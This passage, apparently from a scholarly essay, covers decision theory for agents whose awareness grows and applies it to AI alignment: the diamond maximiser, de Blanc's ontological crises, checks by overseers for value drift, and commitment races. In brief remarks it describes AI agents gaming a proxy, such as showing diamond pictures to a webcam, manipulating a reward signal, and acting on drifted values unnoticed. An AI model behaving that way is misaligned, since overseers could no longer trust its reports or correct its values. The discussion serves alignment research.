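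Paul would not be satisfied by this, because it recovers a value from preferences that the agent already has, and Paul wants to know how she could reach well-reasoned preferences in the first place. Steele and Stefánsson therefore add a principle that links present values to expected future ones. Let f(E) be the outcome of option f if event E occurs, and let v+ be a value function that the agent might have after her awareness has grown, with no other change that would make her less enlightened. Then

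v(f(E) given that she will have v+) = v+(f(E)).

In favourable conditions, the value an agent now gives an outcome is the average of the values she might come to give it, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose the outcome is parenthood under the catch-all, and she gives credence 0.3 to coming to value it at 10, 0.5 to 4, and 0.2 to −5. She should now value it at 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

The principle applies when the agent is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change, expects her credences in the events to stay the same, and is indifferent between the value functions she might end up with. The last condition makes Bradley's relative measure of conditional desirability agree with Joyce's absolute one, so the principle doesn't depend on which measure is correct.

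When her credences may change too, the agent has to average the product of credence and value. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she will give the catch-all a credence of 0.1 and value its outcome at 10, or give it a credence of 0.3 and value its outcome at −10. The expected product is 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−3) = −1. Her present credence in the catch-all should be 0.2, the average of the two, so its present value is −1/0.2 = −5. Averaging the values alone would give 0, because it ignores that she will think the catch-all more likely in the case where she values its outcome less.

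To apply the principle, she asks how someone just like her, but more aware, would judge the outcome. She can look at similar people who have already made the choice, or at her own past decisions of the same sort. Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed a rule of this kind for environmental interventions, where they hold that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would use narrower classes of decisions, such as career changes, where surprises may be moderately good or bad.

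The best reply to Paul seems to be that a childless person may not learn what parenthood is like from parents' testimony, but she may learn how people like her tend to value it. She needs only that value for the calculation. The testimony helps her less if she thinks she is unusual, or if parents' values have changed so much that their judgement no longer predicts the judgement of someone with her values.

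Steele and Stefánsson accept that the principle applies only if the agent can entertain the values she might come to have, so it may rarely apply. They also accept that her present value for an outcome may be undefined even though her later value will be defined. She should consider only the future selves she regards as more enlightened, and need not defer to one whose values have changed so much that she has no reason to trust them. They think she will always have at least a little confidence in some growth that makes her more enlightened. She then knows how to value the outcome supposing that the growth goes well, but she also has to decide what to do about the chance that it won't, which may be large for a prospective parent.

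### The utility of an indescribable consequence

In Karni and Vierø's original model, the agent always thinks her list of consequences is complete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2017) adds a consequence x, meaning "none of the above". With two acts and two known consequences, there are now 3² = 9 states, and the agent can fully describe four of them.

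An act may yield x only in the other five states, in which something unforeseen happens. Nobody can keep a promise to deliver an undiscovered consequence if no discovery occurs. With the conditions for expected utility, and a further one that makes the agent's attitude to x the same whatever an act yields in the describable states, Karni and Vierø prove that she values an act f by

the sum of π(s)·u(f(s)) over the describable states + the sum of π(s)·u*(f(s)) over the others.

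Here π is her probability function, and u* agrees with u on the known consequences but also gives a utility to x. A higher u*(x) means she is more excited about the unknown, and a lower one means she is more afraid of it.

Their example is a choice between an established medication and a new one. Suppose the patient is sure that the old medication has no unforeseen effects, so three of the nine states have probability 0. The others have these probabilities:

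| Old medication | New medication | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 0.45 |
| Failure | Success | 0.25 |
| Success | Failure | 0.10 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.10 |
| Success | Something unforeseen | 0.06 |
| Failure | Something unforeseen | 0.04 |

Let success have utility 1 and failure 0. The old medication has expected utility 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.61 and the new one 0.70 + 0.10·u*(x), so she should take the new one if u*(x) is above −0.9. If u*(x) is −2, the new medication has expected utility 0.50 and she should stay with the old one. The earlier model has only the first four states. With the same relative probabilities, the new medication there has a 78 per cent chance of success and the old one 61 per cent, so she would always take the new one.

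The example also indicates how an observer could tell that someone is aware of her own unawareness. When u*(x) is −2, the patient would rather bet on the new medication succeeding than on the old one, yet she takes the old one, a combination that success and failure alone cannot explain.

When the patient discovers a new consequence, such as nausea, the probabilities of the four describable states keep their ratios to one another. So do the probabilities of the states with something unforeseen, each of which now splits. The utilities of the known consequences stay the same, but the ratio between the total probabilities of the two groups can change. Karni and Vierø distinguish discoveries that make an agent feel less ignorant, as when explorers found unknown regions and fewer remained to be found, from those that make her feel more ignorant, as they think the discovery of atoms did. Suppose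 the patient gives nausea 0.06 and still gives 0.10 to further unforeseen effects. The four old states then share 0.84 instead of 0.90, and her credence in what she used to call "something unforeseen" has risen from 0.10 to 0.16. If all awareness growth is refinement, as de Canson holds, awareness rigidity forbids this change. Karni and Vierø's agent therefore follows reverse Bayesianism within each group of states but not between them.

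Because u*(x) is a single number, the patient must feel the same about the unforeseen effects of an operation as about those of a herbal tea. Steele and Stefánsson let the value of the catch-all depend on the option. They also object to interpreting this value as a general attitude to surprise, an interpretation they regard as a last resort. Their objection is more to the interpretation than to the formula, since u*(x) could equally well be a forecast of how good the unforeseen consequences will be.

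### Many periods of discovery

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends this to an agent who expects to make discoveries repeatedly. The number of possible histories grows quickly. With two actions and one known consequence, there are 4 possible states after one period and 618 possible histories after three, compared with 64 in an ordinary tree that starts with four branches.

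Vierø simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent treats every consequence she can't yet describe the same way, no matter when she might discover it. The value of a plan is then the expected utility of what it yields next period, plus a discount factor times an estimate of its value from then on. In that estimate, everything she may discover in the meantime has the utility of the unknown. When she does discover something, she gives it a utility of its own and may change her plan, though she still thinks the old plan was right given what she was aware of at the time. Her plans are consistent looking forward but not always looking back. In Vierø's application to a market with one asset, discoveries make both prices and price expectations more volatile.

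Vierø also assumes that the agent's attitude to the unknown never changes, and says that this is perhaps the most controversial of the axioms. It would have helped the cinema-goer with a catch-all for unknown genres. After she discovered dramas, the desirability rule forced her to value the remaining unknown genres at −11, whereas Vierø's axiom leaves them at 4. But under this axiom, the agent also can't learn from a run of surprises. A patient whose last five unforeseen side effects were all terrible must be no more afraid of the sixth than she was of the first. That conflicts with Steele and Stefánsson's advice to judge the unknown by past surprises of the same kind, which seems better. Vierø defends the axiom by arguing that the agent knows nothing about the unknown consequences or how their utilities are distributed. This is plausible at the start but less so after many discoveries.

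### How likely is something new?

In these models, the agent decides how probable a discovery is. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an agent who repeatedly draws objects from an unknown source, as a biologist might collect species. Although she can't have a credence about a specific kind of object she has never conceived of, she can have one that the next object will be new, or that it will be the same as the third object she drew.

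Schipper's starting point is that, if the sampling procedure stays the same, only the number of times each object turns up should matter. Drawing the same object twice and then a different one is as likely as drawing one object and then a different one twice. With further conditions on her bets, her credences after T draws that have produced k different objects must be

- (αk + θ)/(T + θ) that the next object is new;
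- (n − α)/(T + θ) that it is a particular object she has already drawn n times.

The number α is at least 0 and below 1, and θ is above −α. An observer can work out both from her choices between bets. A higher θ makes her expect more novelty from the start, and a higher α makes past novelty a stronger sign of more novelty later.

Suppose α = 0.5 and θ = 1, and she has drawn object A six times and object B four times. Her credences are 5.5/11 in A, 3.5/11 in B and 2/11 in something new. If the next draw is a new object, C, they become 5.5/12 in A, 3.5/12 in B, 0.5/12 in C and 2.5/12 in something new. The ratio of A to B is still 5.5 to 3.5, as reverse Bayesianism requires, because drawing C changes only the denominator of those two credences. Her credence in something new has risen from about 0.18 to 0.21, so she feels more ignorant in Karni and Vierø's sense. With α = 0, it would have fallen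 from 1/11 to 1/12.

In this model, reverse Bayesianism follows from conditionalising on beliefs the agent had from the beginning about patterns of old and new objects, so she needs no separate rule for awareness growth. Schipper finds that the principle about sampling order alone does not guarantee constant ratios. The result depends on repeated draws from a stable source, so it suits discovering new species better than inventing a new technology, which may change how likely later discoveries are.

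### Deferring to a more aware self, or resisting her

In their book, Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle for credences like the one for values. If an agent expects to become more aware, and expects nothing to interfere with her reasoning, her present credence in a proposition should equal the average of the credences she might come to have, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose her credence in sunshine is 0.4, but she is certain that greater awareness will lower it to 0.3. She will pay 40 pence now for a bet that returns £1 if it is sunny, and later sell it for 30 pence, so she loses 10 pence whatever the weather.

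This principle is weaker than reverse Bayesianism. In the book's example, the agent gives 0.4 each to sunny and cloudy weather and 0.2 to a catch-all. She thinks greater awareness is equally likely to change her credences in sunny and cloudy to 0.6 and 0.2 or to 0.2 and 0.6. Her present credences equal her expected future credences, although she is certain that the ratio between them will change.

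For preferences, the principle is that someone who expects only her awareness to grow shouldn't expect her ranking of two actions to change. If she prefers the beach to staying at home but expects to prefer home once she becomes aware of the weather she has overlooked, she should be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying at home. Steele and Stefánsson find this irrational because she would be paying to act on less information. They contrast her with a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy so that he can't act on a later wish for another child. His choice can be reasonable because he remembers the sleepless nights better now than he will later.

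The argument for deferring is strong for derived changes. The shopper who already dislikes animal suffering wants her purchases to reflect that, so by her present values she should welcome learning about cages. If she avoided the subject to keep liking brand X, she would frustrate one of her own aims.

The shopper who has never cared about animals has no such reason. By her present values, she would be wasting money if she later paid more for outdoor eggs. Steele and Stefánsson's answer would depend on whether her later self is more enlightened or merely different, but that is harder to judge for values than for credences. Credences can be judged by how close they are to the truth, and a more aware person can get closer to it, but people disagree about whether values have any comparable standard. Someone who thinks that hens' suffering matters regardless of anyone's attitudes will call the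 change a discovery, while someone who thinks that value depends on her own attitudes can say only that her attitudes have changed. Restricting the principle to cases where only awareness changes makes it more plausible, but the agent still has to decide which cases those are.

Because she often can't tell in advance, she has to weigh the two possibilities. Suppose she now prefers one option by 4 and expects to prefer the other by 6 once she is more aware. Let q be her credence that the change will improve her judgement, and suppose that if it doesn't, she trusts her present values. The expected advantage of leaving the choice to her later self, rather than binding herself, is then 6q − 4(1 − q), which is positive if q is above 0.4. The calculation assumes that she can compare the strength of her present and future preferences, as Steele and Stefánsson's principle for values does. She also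 has to estimate q without knowing what she will notice. Perhaps her best evidence is how earlier discoveries changed her, and whether she could explain those changes afterwards by something she had cared about all along.

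## Preserving an AI system's values when its world model gains concepts

The shopper who learns about cages can decide for herself whether to trust her later values, but the people who build an AI system have to decide this for it. They want it to keep pursuing what they asked for after it discovers things that neither they nor it had thought of, and they must choose how it will adapt before they know what those things are.

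### An agent that makes diamonds

A simple example is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent that tries to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. According to Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, diamond is useful here because it can be defined physically. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, and diamond is carbon whose atoms each bond to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power. The example therefore avoids the difficulties of describing complicated human values and computing a good plan, but nobody knows how to write even this program.

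One reason is that the agent's model of matter may change. In an example from *ontology identification*, a companion article, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's model represents each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6 and records which atoms it bonds to. The programmers write a utility function that counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. The agent then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model has no type-6 objects. Common sense suggests that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along and that the agent should now count those. The article calls this step utility rebinding and lists no candidate formula for it.

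Keeping the agent's world model fixed does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent is meant to maximise diamond but can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Its simplest explanation of quantum experiments may then be that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to maximise diamond in the universe outside this computer. Its utility function would be unchanged, but we could not expect it to make diamonds in the real world.

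The agent would make the same choices if it believed the universe might be made of quarks but found everything in such a universe equally good. As with Bolker's alternative representations, its choices therefore cannot determine whether it gives such universes probability 0 or is indifferent to what happens in them.

The programmers could instead have the agent maximise webcam pictures of diamonds, since it will always have a webcam. But the agent could then put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam. The programmers are also likely to meet the original problem long before the agent does new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause it.

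### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

The diamond maximiser faces what de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis. He used "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment, and the crisis is that a goal defined in the old model may have no meaning in the new one. His paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to translate the goal automatically.

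His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent makes an observation that depends only on the new state. The method relies on the possible actions and observations being the same in both models.

De Blanc looks for a function φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, so the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities that φ gives them.

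To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second function, φ⁻¹, which translates old states into new ones but need not be φ's exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other. For example, translating the current state into the old model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. He chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total.

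In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a search program ten times from random starting points, and the best result was the map below. The last column shows his map applied to a goal he did not consider.

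| New place | Old place it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent should still stand at the right end. With the other goal, the middle of the corridor gets half the maximum score. That is a fair compromise if the programmers wanted the agent a little left of centre, but a mistake if they wanted it one step from the left wall. We can't tell which they wanted from the structure of the two models.

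De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and meant it only as a starting point. It also sets the utility of a new state to an average of old utilities, so the agent can never value a discovery above the best thing it already knew of or below the worst. If the cinema-goer valued thrillers at 6 and comedies at 2, she could never value a drama at 9.

### New kinds, split kinds and lost kinds

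Conservative extension, which requires new attitudes to agree with the old ones given the old domain, differs from de Blanc's map. Suppose the diamond maximiser thinks a batch of carbon is equally likely to become diamond or graphite, and values diamond at 10 and graphite at 0. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative.

| Change in the model | What conservative extension fixes | What it leaves open | What de Blanc's map gives |
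|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a kind (fullerenes) | Diamond and graphite stay equally likely, and diamond stays better by 10 | The probability and value of fullerenes | A value between 0 and 10 |
| Splits a kind (carbon-12 and carbon-14 diamond) | Diamond as a whole keeps probability 0.5 and average value 10 | The share of each type, and how the average divides between them | About 10 for both, if they behave alike |
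| Drops the kind altogether | Nothing | Everything about diamond | A best available match, however poor |

Suppose an agent built to make diamond discovers fullerenes, which are hollow molecules in which each carbon atom bonds to three others. If it values them at 1,000, it will turn the universe into fullerenes, and its programmers would say that it had abandoned its goal. Their definition of diamond requires each carbon atom to have four bonds, which implies that fullerenes are worth 0. But the agent will still have extended its values conservatively, because conservative extension only preserves comparisons between old things, and an agent with new options may no longer care much about the old ones.

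Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Arbital's definition counts it as carbon because it allows any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have written that definition. Suppose the agent expects one diamond in a million to consist of carbon-14. It could value a carbon-14 diamond at about 5 million and a carbon-12 diamond at 5, and the average would still be 10. The agent would then stop making carbon-12 diamonds and work on making carbon-14 ones. The rule constrains the value of a kind only in proportion to how common the agent expects that kind to be, so it hardly constrains a rare kind that the agent could manufacture.

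De Blanc's map does better here because it gives the same value to things that behave alike. This would be a fault in an agent that buys eggs, since the agent would keep treating caged and outdoor eggs as equally good if they looked and cooked the same.

Now suppose the programmers' goal was about carbon atoms as basic, indivisible objects, and the new model has no such objects. An embedding maps each old proposition to a new one, and the only faithful counterpart of "diamond" is the contradiction. If "graphite" still has a consistent counterpart, that is all that remains of the old domain, so awareness rigidity requires the agent to give the contradiction a credence of 0.5 given graphite, which is impossible. If "graphite" also maps to the contradiction, so does the old domain, and the agent cannot conditionalise on a contradiction. In both cases, there is no embedding that the rule could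 use.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø's version of reverse Bayesianism allows old states to disappear and preserves the probability ratios among those that remain. The diamond maximiser would therefore keep its beliefs about everything except diamonds, which it was supposed to value. De Blanc's method still produces a map, because some φ always fits best. The programmers might at least be able to tell from the size of the remaining mismatch that the fit is poor.

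The discovery of nuclear physics is a split if "carbon atom" meant whatever bonds in a certain way, and a loss if it meant a basic object of type 6.

### Using the rules to check for changed values

Conservative extension may be most useful in AI as a test. If overseers have matched a system's old concepts to its new ones and can measure its credences and values, they can check whether its attitudes given the old domain are the same after a discovery as before. If the gap in value between diamond and graphite has fallen from 10 to 4, the system's values have changed in a way that the discovery of fullerenes alone doesn't explain, and the overseers can investigate before letting it act. They can do this without having a theory of which values are good, forming an opinion about fullerenes, or inspecting every part of the new model.

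*Natural Latents* (2025) bears on the matching that the test needs. It considers two agents that make the same predictions using different internal concepts, and gives conditions that guarantee one agent's concepts are functions of the other's. One of its motivating questions is whether scientific concepts carry over to new theories. But an old theory and its replacement usually disagree about some observations, so the guarantee would cover at most the area where they agree.

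*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a translation between two sets of numerical features as a linear map that recovers one set exactly from the other. With such a map from new features to old ones, overseers could translate the new model's features and then apply the old value function, as de Blanc does. An exact translation is more trustworthy than a best fit, but it exists in fewer cases.

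The case against relying on the rules is that the matching involves most of the difficult decisions, some of them about values. *Ontology identification* compares carbon-14 with chimpanzees. People who have valued whole human minds may come to see a mind as a combination of brain areas and abilities, only some of which chimpanzees have. When they decide how the word "person" applies to the new categories, they also decide how much chimpanzees matter. An agent unsure about such a question could ask its programmers, but its concept of a programmer might also depend on the old model, and then it would not know whom to ask.

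The rules also preserve coarse values whether they are good or bad. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of transparency in AI systems, a concept that has split into explaining things clearly and representing them faithfully. A system may do the first without the second. Suppose people rated clear explanations at 6 because they assumed they were faithful, and the system now recognises that a quarter of them are not and values those at −10. As with the Icelanders' coal, the desirability rule keeps the average at 6, so the system has to value faithful explanations at about 11.3 or stop treating unfaithful ones as bad. *The Specification Trap* also says that retraining on new preference data won't help, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people who have learned the distinction can use it in new ratings, but it is true of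 the ratings developers already have.

A defender could reply that a preserved mistake is easier to deal with than an unpredictable change. If the system keeps the 6, people who notice the problem know where it is and can correct it. This argument is good for systems that people supervise closely but weak for a system that acts on the 6 before anyone notices. A system that passes the test may therefore have kept a bad value. Failure is also ambiguous, because new concepts can be evidence about old propositions, as in Steele and Stefánsson's example of the cinema owner, so a system that fails may have learned something.

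### Commitments made before the agent knew enough

A system that discovers new possibilities may have made commitments before it knew of them. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on an AI alignment forum, considers this problem for updateless agents. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have been best to adopt at the start, even if another action looks better after it observes something.

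The post uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but knows exactly how she will respond. With illustrative payoffs, Alice gets 1 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. Once the predictor has dared, she does better by swerving. But if she will dare whatever happens, the predictor foresees this and swerves, so she gets 1. An updateless Alice therefore plans to dare.

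She has not thought of a "crazy" predictor, who dares no matter what she plans. When she sees the predictor dare, the possibility occurs to her. A closed-minded agent ignores it and keeps to the plan. Using what she is now aware of, an open-minded agent works out the probability p she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. She then follows the plan that would have been best given p. Planning to dare is worth (1 − p)·1 − 10p = 1 − 11p. Planning to swerve if the predictor dares is worth −1, because a normal predictor will foresee it and dare. She should swerve if p is above 2/11.

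Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help Alice find p in this example, because she had only one hypothesis about the predictor and so has no ratio of probabilities to preserve. The post's appendix discusses reverse Bayesianism as a way to set priors after awareness growth, but notes objections from Mahtani and from Steele and Stefánsson.

Open-mindedness can make an agent exploitable. If p is 0.3, a normal predictor knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 1. The post also describes an agent that revises its plans only when doing so cannot make it exploitable, but it favors the exploitable kind. It argues that Alice would have planned to swerve anyway if she had been aware of crazy predictors from the start.

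The argument for applying this to advanced AI concerns commitment races, in which agents have a reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. An early artificial general intelligence might commit to a bargaining policy before it has conceived of the other side's idea of fairness, and the result could be catastrophic. An open-minded system could think further and revise the commitment without giving up updatelessness.

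A commenter on the post objected that agents could still race to influence one another by making threats that the others had not thought of. The writers replied that this gives others a reason to tell an agent only about things it would have wanted to know. Their reply assumes that greater awareness improves the agent's judgement. But an adversary can choose which possibilities to reveal, and someone who has heard about crazy predictors but not about bluffers may make worse decisions than someone who has heard of neither.

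The post leaves open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. The question doesn't arise in its example, because a crash is equally bad whoever the predictor is. But a diamond maximiser that discovers nuclei would have to work out what goal it should have had from the start. Alice can use her present judgement to set p, whereas the maximiser's present judgement is itself in doubt.

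### Learning agents that discover new variables

Reinforcement learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards received after acting, often avoid this difficulty because the reward comes from outside the agent. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes a learner that starts without some of the variables and actions it needs. An expert who knows the whole problem occasionally tells it that another action would have been better. If two pieces of advice seem to conflict, the learner asks the expert what differed between the two situations, and the answer introduces a new variable. If no reward function over the variables it considers relevant fits the rewards it has received, it asks which variable is missing.

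The learner keeps the relative probabilities of its old hypotheses when it learns of a new variable. Suppose it gives probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that whether a robot gets wet depends only on rain, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it depends on rain and location. It then hears about umbrellas. It reserves a fixed share of probability, say 0.1, for hypotheses that include the new variable. The old hypotheses get 0.72 and 0.18, and the same hypotheses with umbrellas added get 0.08 and 0.02, so the ratio is four to one in both pairs.

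The learner also keeps its old value estimates, assuming that a newly discovered factor makes no difference until experience shows otherwise. This resembles the desirability rule with the further assumption that both halves of a split state are worth the same. Innes and Lascarides tested the approach on a small problem in which a robot fetches coffee and on a factory problem with 774,144 combinations of state and action. The factory learner's initial model includes only the goal of connecting two widgets, though the true reward also depends on making products of the quality demanded. In both problems, the learner that kept its old beliefs and values reached good behaviour sooner than one that started again after each discovery.

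These results show that old estimates are a useful starting point when later rewards can correct them, but provide no evidence about an agent without such rewards. If keeping the old values had been a mistake, the factory learner would have found out from its next rewards, whereas the diamond maximiser has only its own interpretation of "diamond". De Blanc rejected defining an agent's goal by a reward signal because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Theoretical work still commonly assumes that rewards are observable. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models agents who revise their causal beliefs, and treats utility as a variable whose value the agent can presumably always learn, whatever else it observes.

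Learners of this kind also tend to assume that concepts are never lost. An earlier paper by Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, describes a farming agent that learns about a fungus and a fungicide after its barley crop fails. The agent's first set of variables may be "incomplete rather than wrong", so it adds variables but never removes any. It can revise how much reward it expects in each situation, but the set of variables that the reward depends on can only grow.

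In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a later method for an agent that reaches states it did not know existed, and they cite reverse Bayesianism as a predecessor. The agent keeps its value estimates for known states and gives each new state the average of those estimates until it learns more. They prove that the total reward the agent loses, compared with the best possible policy, grows more slowly than the number of attempts. This bound is comparable to those for algorithms that know every state from the beginning.

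The proof depends on what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, which holds that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one. Without it, the average would be too low for some new states to serve as the optimistic estimate the agent acts on. For the cinema-goer, the condition would mean that, with high probability, no undiscovered genre is worth more than 4. The proof also assumes that any action can lead from any state to any other, so the agent soon discovers everything. Using the average is a reasonable way to start learning about new states, but it doesn't tell an agent what to value when no further rewards are coming.

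Some methods reuse what an agent learned under one reward function when the reward changes. For a given way of behaving, the agent learns how much of each feature of the world to expect in future. These expectations are called successor features. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the agent can evaluate its behaviour under a new reward by changing the weights. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the features must be defined in advance and may miss important aspects of the environment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that an agent may not need to be given the features, but that the guarantees still assume one shared set of features can express all future rewards. An agent whose only feature is how much diamond it has made can learn to want more or less diamond, but no choice of weights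 will make it prefer carbon-12 to carbon-14.
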